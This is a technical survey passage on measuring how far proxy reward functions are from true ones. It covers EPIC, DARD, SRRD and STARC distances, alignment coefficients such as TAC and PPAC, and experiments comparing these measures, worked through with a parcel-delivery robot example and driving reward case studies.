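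Skalse and colleagues raise more basic objections. DARD has no proven limit on regret. The last term of its formula depends on s and s' together, which no shaping term can do, so the canonical form may not be equivalent to the reward it came from. Applying the formula twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Finally, they construct a three-state loop in which two rewards are zero for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones, yet DARD assigns them a nonzero distance. This example is a less serious problem than the missing regret bound, because its correlation gives weight to impossible moves, whereas Wulfe and colleagues sampled transitions from the environment.

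### When most transitions are missing

Sometimes a researcher has only a batch of recorded transitions with their rewards, and cannot get the rewards for any others. EPIC's sample formula divides by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones, so each missing transition in effect counts as a reward of zero, and the shaping no longer cancels.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* illustrates this with an eight-state example in which every transition has a reward of 1. It then applies random shaping, with potentials between -20 and 20. All the shaped versions should have the same canonical value, 0, and they do when the sample includes every transition. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the values is 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing, both large compared with the original reward of 1.

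The paper's own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has a canonical form with eight terms instead of four:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

E is an average and A is a random action. S₁ stands for the states that follow s', and S₂ for those that follow s. S₃ is every state from which the sample contains a move, and S₄ is every state those moves lead to. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Most terms therefore use moves from a state to its own successors, which a sample is likely to contain. Only the last two terms pair states that may be unrelated, but the sample should still contain some of those moves, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is essentially part of S₃.

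The paper proves limits on how much shaping can remain in each canonical form, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These worst-case limits assume that the sample contains nearly all the moves from states to their own successors. The definition of relative error also divides by the number of terms in the formula, so part of SRRD's advantage may come from having more terms. SRRD isn't much slower than DARD despite the extra terms, but both are slower than EPIC. With batches of 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of a million operations and the other two on the order of a billion.

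### STARC

Skalse and colleagues first decided what a distance between reward functions should guarantee, then looked for distances that provide those guarantees. The result is the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family. An earlier abstract, *A general framework for reward function distances*, had already treated EPIC as a special case of a wider class and argued that EPIC and DARD handle only some of the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

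They miss one kind of change, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. Skalse and colleagues call it S'-redistribution. Suppose the neighbour is at home half the time. One reward function gives the robot 0.6 for going to the neighbour whether or not the neighbour is in, and another gives 1.2 if the neighbour is in and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.6 under both, so every policy has the same expected return. For a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of rescaling, shaping and S'-redistribution.

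A STARC distance must remove all of these. The most practical canonical form is value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

S' is drawn from the transition rule, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The canonical reward for an action is the expected return from taking it once and then following the fixed policy, minus the expected return from following the fixed policy from the start. Averaging over S' removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel the shaping. For the parcel robot, V is the average of the three rewards, and the formula reduces to subtracting that average from each reward, as in the table above.

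The next step is to divide by a norm, and the last is to measure the distance between the results. There is some choice of norm and distance measure. With L2 norms, the STARC distance to the true reward is 1.19 for P and 0.62 for Q, twice the Pearson distances. The canonical form can also vary. Skalse and colleagues describe one that uses the smallest member of each equivalence class, which is easier to reason about but harder to compute than value-adjusted levelling.

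### Why the distance tracks the worst loss

STARC distances satisfy the inequality L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d, where d is the distance between the true reward and the proxy, and L and U are positive constants. W is the most true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that the proxy scores at least as high, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues call the upper bound on W soundness and the lower bound completeness.

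The parcel robot's policies can be drawn as points in a triangle with corners A, B and C, where an even mix of A and C is halfway along the edge between them. A reward function tilts the triangle so that the height of each point is its expected reward, and policies with equal rewards lie on straight contour lines. Under P, C is on the same contour line as a policy that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, since both are worth 0.6. The true reward is 0 for C and 0.84 for the mix. A robot can therefore move from the mix to C and lose 0.84 of the true range while its expected reward under P stays the same.

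That is the largest possible loss under P; under Q it is 0.59. If the proxy's contour lines were parallel to those of the true reward and sloped the same way, moving along them would lose nothing. The greater the angle between the two slopes, the greater the possible loss. In larger environments, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid in which each point represents how often a policy makes each transition, but the idea is the same. Every STARC distance equals the angle between the two slopes, up to constant factors.

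| Reward function | STARC distance (L2) | Largest loss W | W divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Q | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Proxy P | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Exact opposite of the true reward | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why the inequality needs two constants. For this robot, U must be at least 0.95 and L at most 0.50.

To prove soundness, suppose the standardised proxy and true rewards differ by at most δ on any transition. Since the discounts add up to 1/(1 − γ), any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). If one policy scores at least as high as another under the proxy, its true return can be lower than the other's by at most twice that amount, once for the error in each policy's score. Converting this bound from standardised units into a share of the true range multiplies it by another constant.

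The two halves together also imply that STARC is in a sense unique. If two distances d₁ and d₂ are each sound and complete, then completeness of d₁ gives L₁ × d₁ ≤ W, and soundness of d₂ gives W ≤ U₂ × d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument with d₁ and d₂ swapped bounds d₂ by a constant times d₁, so neither distance can be small while the other is large.

Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. I think that slightly overstates the result. Two distances that agree up to constants can still rank two proxies differently, and the choice of norm made a noticeable difference in their own trials. The theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions. And W is a demanding standard, as they acknowledge, because it counts the worst change of policy that the proxy allows, even if no learning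 algorithm would make it. Q looks bad because of a switch from B to a policy that nearly always drops the parcel in the road, and a robot learning to maximise Q has no particular reason to make that switch.

### The objection to EPIC, and the price of STARC

Skalse and colleagues accept EPIC's regret bound and extend it from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but they object that it measures the loss against the size of the reward function, ‖R_A‖₂. Designers want to know how much of the achievable return they might lose, and ‖R_A‖₂ can be huge even when the gap between the best and worst achievable returns is tiny.

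For example, suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, a proxy gives 0, 0.6 and 1, and both give 1,000 for a fourth option that the robot can never take. With equal weight on all four, the Pearson distance is only about 0.0008, because the shared 1,000 dominates the comparison. Yet a robot that follows the proxy will drop the parcel in the road and lose all the true reward it could have earned. EPIC's bound still holds, but it grows with the size of the reward, which is now in the hundreds, so it allows a loss this large. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense for any environment. It isn't complete either, because it assigns a nonzero distance to the two rewards for visiting the neighbour, even though they rank all policies alike.

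STARC's distance of zero between these two reward functions holds only while the neighbour is at home half the time. If the robot moves to a street where the neighbour is always in, the second reward function gives 1.2 for going to the neighbour and only 1 for handing the parcel to the customer, so a robot that maximises it makes the wrong choice. EPIC gives the two reward functions a distance above zero on both streets.

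Skalse and colleagues mention versions of STARC that don't need the transition rule but have weaker guarantees. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that estimating V can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. This objection is fair for large environments, but the policy behind V never changes, and one can choose it to make V easy to estimate.

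### Weaker and stronger standards

For some purposes, a reward function doesn't have to rank every policy correctly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer a person's reward function while that person is still finding out what they like, such as a film recommender whose user hasn't discovered thrillers yet. The paper compares three kinds of error, from weak to strong.

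The best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking the action with the highest estimated reward. A stricter measure turns each reward function R into a policy that chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. It then compares the two policies by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The strictest measures take a norm of the difference between the two reward functions, such as the L∞ norm, which is the largest difference on any action. This comparison is meaningful only if the rewards of both functions have the same total.

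Applied to a single decision by the parcel robot, with β = 1, these measures give:

| Measure | Proxy P | Proxy Q | True reward × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Largest difference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Pearson distance | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0 |

Best response cannot distinguish P from the true reward as long as the customer is at home. The two stronger measures can, but they penalise the tripled reward more than either proxy, even though it is equivalent to the true reward. They are meant for a setting where the scale of a reward is informative, because someone who cares more about the difference between two options will choose the worse one less often.

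The standard an observer can meet depends on the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well on best response by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else. The total error is at most 1 more than the learner's total regret. But no method can guarantee a small error on the stronger measures. A robot that hands every parcel to the customer might be maximising the true reward, P or Q, and watching it for longer doesn't show which.

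An observer can infer more about the rewards if the learner settles into choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βR(a)). With the true rewards and β = 1, the robot would choose A 49% of the time, B 33% and C 18%. The natural logarithm of 49/33 is about 0.4, the difference in reward between A and B. An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the reward differences from the frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the L∞ norm goes to zero if the learner improves fast enough and keeps trying every action. The guarantee weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer, so the observer learns least about the actions the learner most avoids. They have only a conjecture for the KL divergence.

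## How can a reward be scored when the true one is unknown?

Nobody has written down a complete reward function for driving, but almost everyone would agree that a car should stay parked rather than set off and crash. Such judgements can stand in for the true reward. Researchers ask people to rank several sequences of events, calculate each one's return under the reward function, and compare the two rankings. This requires no training run and works for both hand-written functions and neural networks.

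### Crashing, parking and arriving

Knox and colleagues made the comparison by hand for published driving rewards. They examined 10 of the 19 publications they had reviewed and imagined three cases for each: the car reaches its destination, it drives well but crashes halfway, or it stays parked. A collision seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to check.

Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. A car that leaves its lane entirely loses 2, and total collision damage costs 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, crashing halfway is worth 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, staying parked is worth 0 and arriving is worth 1,003. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, so Knox and colleagues don't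 judge it by real-world safety standards.)

The remaining two put the trips in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked a harder question. How often may a car crash before staying parked becomes the better choice? If p is the chance of arriving safely, the two options are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arriving) + (1 − p) × G(crashing)

One of the two rewards was for crossing a road junction. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, the total is 0.8 for arriving and −10.1 for crashing halfway. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit gets −1. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting, on average, if the probability of getting across is above 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. At that threshold, the car gets across about five times for every crash. Since the crossing is only some 20 metres long, it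 crashes about once every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these thresholds with US accident figures. All nine rewards scored driving above parking even for a car that crashes more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest one still did so for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they estimated those teenagers do. They had to guess some speeds and distances, but the gap is so large that other reasonable guesses would hardly change the conclusion.

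Knox and colleagues argue that the reward specification shouldn't change with the agent's skill. One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner crashes a lot, so under a realistic penalty it would correctly learn not to drive and would never get any practice. Knox and colleagues consider this a problem of guidance. Designers could start from a competent policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

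### A driver's test

A few comparisons like these can expose a bad reward, but passing them doesn't prove a reward is good. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short "driver's test" that does prove it. They call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible.

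Their main proofs assume that the robot maximises its own reward, and that this reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can then ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have produced the other answer. With well-chosen questions, the weights that remain all lead to behaviour that is optimal for the human.

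Sometimes very few questions are enough to verify a robot. In a small grid representing an island, the human's reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue cell. Two questions verify any robot in this grid: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and whether it would rather cross white cells than blue ones. In a driving simulator, where the test had to be built from preferences alone, some tests built from simulated human answers classified every candidate correctly, including one with only six questions. A pilot with real people's answers reached 72% accuracy.

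A tester who can only watch the robot act can never verify it with certainty, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design environments and read the robot's entire policy in each needs only two of them to verify the robot for every environment with the same states and the same human reward.

The test is always pass or fail, and the standard is optimal behaviour. For the parcel robot with the customer at home, the test would check whether a reward ranks the customer above both the neighbour and the road. Proxy P does. Its error is in how it compares the neighbour with the road, but the test omits that comparison because it doesn't affect the best policy in that environment. If a reward fails, the result doesn't show the designer whether it needs a small correction or a fresh start.

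### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison into a score. A person ranks some trajectories, or at least some pairs of them. The items can also be mixtures, such as a trip that ends well nine times in ten. The reward function ranks the same items by expected return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how far the two rankings agree. It uses a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, called tau-b:

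TAC = (c − d) / √((c + d + t_r)(c + d + t_h))

Here c is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and d is the number in opposite orders. t_r is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and t_h is the number that tie only in the human ranking. Like the ordinary τ, the result ranges from −1 to 1.

The paper's example is again about driving. The reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks arriving first, then the gamble, parking and crashing. Most people would rank parking above the gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

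To see what the tie correction does, take a reward that pays 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else. The gamble is now worth 9, and parking ties with crashing. Four pairs agree, one disagrees and one ties under the reward, which gives 3/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55. Without ties, the score is simply twice the accuracy minus 1, where accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. (Accuracy is also the usual score for language-model reward models.)

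The gamble serves the same purpose as the calculation by Knox and colleagues. If the designer lowers the return for crashing from −50 to −91, the value of the gamble falls to −0.1, which puts it below parking, and the score rises to 1. But driving still has a higher expected return than parking for a car that crashes on one trip in eleven. The list would require something close to human safety only if it included a gamble with a far smaller chance of a crash.

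### Shaping and starting points

TAC uses only the order of the returns, so multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change TAC. Potential-based shaping lowers the return of an endless trajectory by the potential of its starting state, so two trajectories are guaranteed to keep their order only if they start in the same state.

Suppose instead that one trip starts at home and has a return of 5, while another starts at the airport and has a return of 3. A potential of 10 at home and 0 at the airport changes these returns to −5 and 3. This reverses their order, even though shaping doesn't change how an agent should behave. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that some shaping can always reverse the order when the starting distributions differ. TAC is invariant to every shaping exactly when the two items in each compared pair share a starting distribution.

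The proofs assume endless trajectories, while people usually judge short clips. If the clips differ in length, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the return of a long clip more than that of a short one. Cutting a trajectory short also leaves a shaping term for its last state. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) deals with the difference in length by using the average reward per step, but the shaping term remains.

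### Finding the fault in Q

For the parcel robot, people would rank the customer (A) first, the neighbour (B) second and the road (C) last. Proxy P reverses the last two, so two of the three pairs match the human ranking, one doesn't, and its TAC is 0.33. Proxy Q ranks all three actions correctly and scores 1, even though it values the neighbour at 0.01 instead of 0.6.

Adding a mixture to the list exposes this fault. The mixture is a coin toss between A and C, worth 0.5, and Q wrongly ranks it above B. Q now ranks one pair in six wrongly, so its score drops to 0.67. P now ranks two pairs wrongly, and its score stays at 0.33.

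Not every mixture would lower Q's score, though. If the robot chose A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, the mixture would be worth 0.7 under both Q and the true reward, which is more than B is worth under either, and Q would still score 1. TAC also counts errors without weighing them. A proxy that valued B at 0.49 would make the same mistake about the coin toss and get the same 0.67 as Q. But by the measure W from the previous sections, that proxy puts at most 0.11 of the true return at risk, compared with 0.59 for Q.

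Mixtures of outcomes also matter for realistic rewards. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a taxi for the share of the route it completes, which seems sensible for any single trip. But this gives the same average reward to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

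### Ranking instead of training

TAC can compare a reward function with another reward function as well as with a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) grades learned rewards this way, as does *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), which argues for scoring alignment directly instead of training policies.

Part of the paper's argument is that finding an optimal policy is intractable for tasks such as giving insulin to a diabetic patient, one of its test tasks, which runs for 5,760 steps. The other part is that a trained policy shows only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest, whereas TAC checks how the reward ranks every trajectory in a set. According to the paper, TAC is a strong measure of alignment if that set is large and diverse enough.

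The second part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the designers will get the highest-ranked behaviour. The paper uses 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. Suppose a learned reward ranks the trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 499 pairs are then in the wrong order and the score is 0.992, yet an agent choosing among the 500 would pick the worst.

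The 500 trajectories also come from an agent at various stages of training on the true reward. An agent trained on a faulty reward might do something that appears in none of them, as with the remote spot in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage. A high TAC is therefore good evidence about the behaviour in those trajectories, but not necessarily about new behaviour that emerges in training.

A score that is quick to compute can still save a lot of training. Ma and colleagues use TAC to filter reward functions that a language model writes for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Fully training an agent for this game takes about ten days on one high-end processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. In each round, the language model proposes a batch of reward functions. The system scores each one against the preferences collected so far and trains agents only on the best. A second model then supplies new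 preferences based on videos of these agents, so the reward functions are scored against another AI system's judgement.

### A ladder of policies

Human comparisons of good and bad trajectories give little information about the trajectories in between. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to fill this gap by generating a series of policies in a known order. They call their score the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC).

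The data are pairs of trajectories with the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected. The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert policy that is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from another policy. It then works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred trajectories. The value of an action is the true return from taking it once and then following the expert.
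2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom rung of the ladder.
3. Improve the policy step by step, making actions with high expert values more likely, until it matches the expert.
4. Keep K policies from along the way, spaced roughly evenly in value.
5. Run each of these policies from the starting states in the data and average the return that the candidate reward gives it.
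6. Compare the candidate's ranking with the order of the ladder, and average the result over the starting states.

Each improvement in step 3 follows the rule

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/α)

A(s, a) is the expert value of the action minus the average expert value of the actions the current policy takes, and α is the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact values, every step raises the true return from every state.

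Step 6 compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is 1 − 6S/(K(K² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each policy's two ranks. Like TAC, PPAC is unaffected by positive rescaling and shaping, because it only compares policies from the same starting state. The ladder only has to be built once, no matter how many rewards are scored.

For the parcel robot, a single choice ends the task, so the expert's action values are just the true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. Take the robot that starts by dropping most parcels in the road, and suppose the estimates are perfect. The ladder might then look like this:

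| Rung | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | True return | Return under P | Return under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 16% | 41% | 43% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 32% | 47% | 21% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P ranks the bottom rung third, above rungs 2 and 3, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and its PPAC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Q ranks every rung correctly and scores 1. Yet rungs 1 and 2 are worse than always choosing B, and Q scores them higher, as it did the coin toss. PPAC doesn't detect this error because always choosing B is not one of the rungs. A ladder covers only one route from bad behaviour to good, so a reward can rank every rung correctly and still be wrong about behaviour off that route.

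### The missing expert values

The estimates in step 1 are a more serious problem. As Skalse and colleagues pointed out, demonstrations are limited in what they reveal: an expert who always hands the parcel to the customer gives no evidence about whether the neighbour is better than the road. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact reward cannot be recovered from demonstrations, but cite methods that estimate the expert's action values instead, which are the same as the reward in a one-step task.

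If the estimates swapped the values of B and C, the ladder would follow P's order. With five evenly spaced rungs, P would then score 1 and the true reward only 0.9. The preferences show that the top of the ladder is better than the bottom, but the order of the rungs in between depends on an estimate that the data may not support.

The assumption that the expert is optimal can also fail. Wang and colleagues call it plausible because the preferred trajectories are usually the best examples available. But a preference only ranks one trajectory above another. Suppose the data compare a robot that leaves parcels with the neighbour to one that mostly drops them in the road. The method treats the first robot as the expert, so a reward that gives 1 for delivery to the neighbour and 0 for delivery to the customer gets a perfect score.

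Wang and colleagues report that PPAC gave different scores to some rewards that TAC scored alike. They acknowledge that poor value estimates undermine the guarantee of improvement, and that a high score is valid only within what the provided trajectories cover.

### People who disagree or make mistakes

Both coefficients treat human judgements as the standard, so errors in the judgements become errors in the score. TAC assumes that the human ranking is consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can agree with all three preferences, and the highest possible score is 0.33.

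Groups can produce such a circle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three experts rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among the people whose interests count. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) leave reconciling several experts to future work.

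Random mistakes are easier to handle. If 10% of the labels are wrong and there are no ties, a perfect reward has an expected TAC of 0.8, because it matches 90% of the labels and contradicts the rest. Someone who sees a score of 0.8 cannot tell whether the reward or the labels are at fault. But the perfect reward still has the highest expected score of any candidate, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

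Muslimani and colleagues prove a version of this for Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation of TAC that can train a reward model directly. It is the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so as α grows, each pair counts as simply right or wrong. The proof allows people to make more mistakes on similar trajectories than on very different ones, which is realistic. It also assumes that some available reward model agrees with all the correct labels.

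Because the curve levels off, pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong have little effect on training. Muslimani and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since such pairs may reflect human error or something the person knew that the reward's features don't capture. But such a pair might also be the only example that shows what the reward is missing. Once a reward model has been trained on a set of preferences, its TAC on that set is no longer an independent test.

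### Behaviour that nobody has judged

People can rank only a few trajectories, so the choice of trajectories matters. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that they show different kinds of behaviour. In its small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and with 25 trajectories the average was 0.93. The standard was the task's own score rather than human opinion, and the large set came from the same kind of agents as the small one. The result shows that a small sample can represent a larger one, but gives little information about behaviour missing from both.

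Some differences are too small for anyone to judge by watching. For example, nobody can tell from video clips whether a car will crash once in 100,000 km or once in a million. Knox and colleagues got their thresholds from accident statistics, which exist because millions of people already drive. A new kind of task may have no such record.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes a way to compare outcomes without collecting or watching trajectories. Language models first choose a few features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates hypothetical trajectories by picking a total for each feature from a plausible range. A judge chooses the better of two hypothetical outcomes, which differ in at most two features to make the choice easier. These comparisons can cover outcomes that no agent has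 yet produced, but the judge sees only the chosen features, and the resulting reward depends on nothing else.

Some of the invented outcomes could never happen. The paper's labels came from known reward functions and a language model, so it is still unknown whether people can meaningfully judge outcomes that may be physically impossible.

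## How have these measures been tested?

The theorems behind EPIC and STARC guarantee that a small distance limits the loss, but their constants are too loose to predict how well a particular agent will do. The two alignment coefficients, TAC and PPAC, have no comparable guarantee, so researchers also test the measures experimentally. Every test compares the score with a standard, and the choice of standard limits what the result can show. The standard may be regret calculated in a small environment, the returns of trained agents, an order built into a set of rewards, or the choices people make with the score's help.

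### Correlation with regret

In a small enough environment, a computer can find the best policy for any reward function directly, so the results don't depend on a learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, and several random reward functions for each, which gave them 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they calculated the regret and the distance under 223 measures, each a different combination of canonical form, norm to divide by and way of taking the distance.

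| Canonical form | Norms | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2 for both steps | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 for both steps | 0.782 |
| STARC (value-adjusted levelling) | L2 for both steps | 0.856 |
| STARC (value-adjusted levelling) | L1 for both steps | 0.873 |
| EPIC | L∞ for both steps, weighted in the first | 0.052 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line fit to the distances would account for about 61% of the variation in regret for EPIC and 73% for STARC with the same norms. STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance, so its advantage did not depend on choosing a favorable norm. Eight of the ten best measures used this form. The other two used a version that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. That version did as well as the full one only with norms that weight each transition by its probability. These norms ignore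 impossible transitions, which may have nearly the same effect as removing redistribution.

The last row of the table shows that the choice of norm matters when building a distance from parts. This distance uses EPIC's canonical form, but with L∞ norms, which depend only on the largest single value, the correlation almost disappears.

In some ways the test is unfair to EPIC, which ignores the transition rule so that it stays valid in other environments. The experiment never moves a reward function to a new environment, so EPIC has the disadvantage of ignoring the rule without the benefit.

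The test also puts STARC at a disadvantage because it counts regret only for optimal policies. Proxy Q from the parcel example has no regret of this kind, but its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.62 because Q misranks policies that choose at random. Such pairs lower STARC's correlation even though the distance behaves as its theorems say it should.

A designer's candidates also differ from random rewards because most of them will be roughly right. A measure that can distinguish terrible rewards from mediocre ones may still not show which of two decent ones is better. Skalse and colleagues describe their evidence on which version of STARC works best as indicative rather than conclusive.

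### Predicting trained agents

A distance should also predict the result of training on the reward with a real learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward. One learned from reward labels, one from comparisons of trajectories, and two from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model and an agent against each other. They then trained new agents on each reward with nine random seeds.

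*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also tests the reward functions in a second maze, where the wall has been moved. An agent trained in the first maze would run into the moved wall, so the paper uses the same reward functions to train new agents in the second maze. The EPIC distances were all computed in the first maze.

| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
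|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned models in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and the two models it placed far from the true reward produced bad agents in both mazes. The baseline based on the nearest equivalent reward was much less stable. It put the states-only AIRL model 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison model under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad coverage, such as confining the agent to a tiny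 region without the goal. EPIC's ranking changed under only one of the bad distributions, whereas the ranking based on correlating episode returns changed under all of them.

With only four models, in two clumps, the result shows only that EPIC can separate two good rewards from two bad ones. Among the good rewards, agents in the maze with the moved wall did best when trained on the reward from comparisons and worst when trained on the true reward, which reverses the order the distances predict. This may be noise in training, but if so, the experiment cannot show whether EPIC would help a designer choose between good candidates. Checkpoints from the reward models' own training add some evidence, since distance and regret rose and fell together across them.

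Gleave and colleagues included Mirage, with its remote false goal, as a trap. Under random coverage its distance was 0.017, less than half that of the best learned model. A designer choosing the reward with the smallest distance would have picked Mirage, yet agents trained on it were among the worst in both mazes. Expert coverage was even more misleading, since it gave Mirage an estimated distance of 0.00005, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Only mixed coverage raised Mirage's distance, to 0.397.

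The mixture detected Mirage, but this is weak evidence that designers will choose suitable coverage, because the people who chose the mixture had also built Mirage as a trap.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, which introduced DARD, reports a less favourable result for EPIC. It compared learned rewards in two simulated domains, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm, and DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. The paper attributes the difference to impossible transitions, but EPIC handled learned rewards in PointMaze, so the effect of these transitions seems to vary between domains.

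### Do higher alignment scores go with higher returns?

For TAC, the 2026 paper *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* contains the makings of a similar test. Its method, R4, learns a reward from ratings such as "bad" or "good". The paper compares R4 with four other ways of learning rewards from feedback while the agent trains. In three simulated tasks it reports both the TAC between each learned reward and the task's own reward, and the final return of the agents. It treats these as separate results, but they can be put side by side:

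| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |

For the walker, TAC and return rank the methods in the same order. For the humanoid, the orders nearly match, and the exceptions involve returns of 5 and 6, which all amount to failure. For the cheetah, RbRL ranks last on both, but the order of the other four methods is reversed. R4 has the second-lowest TAC and by far the highest return. Across the three tasks, TAC and return agree on the order of 22 of the 30 pairs of methods.

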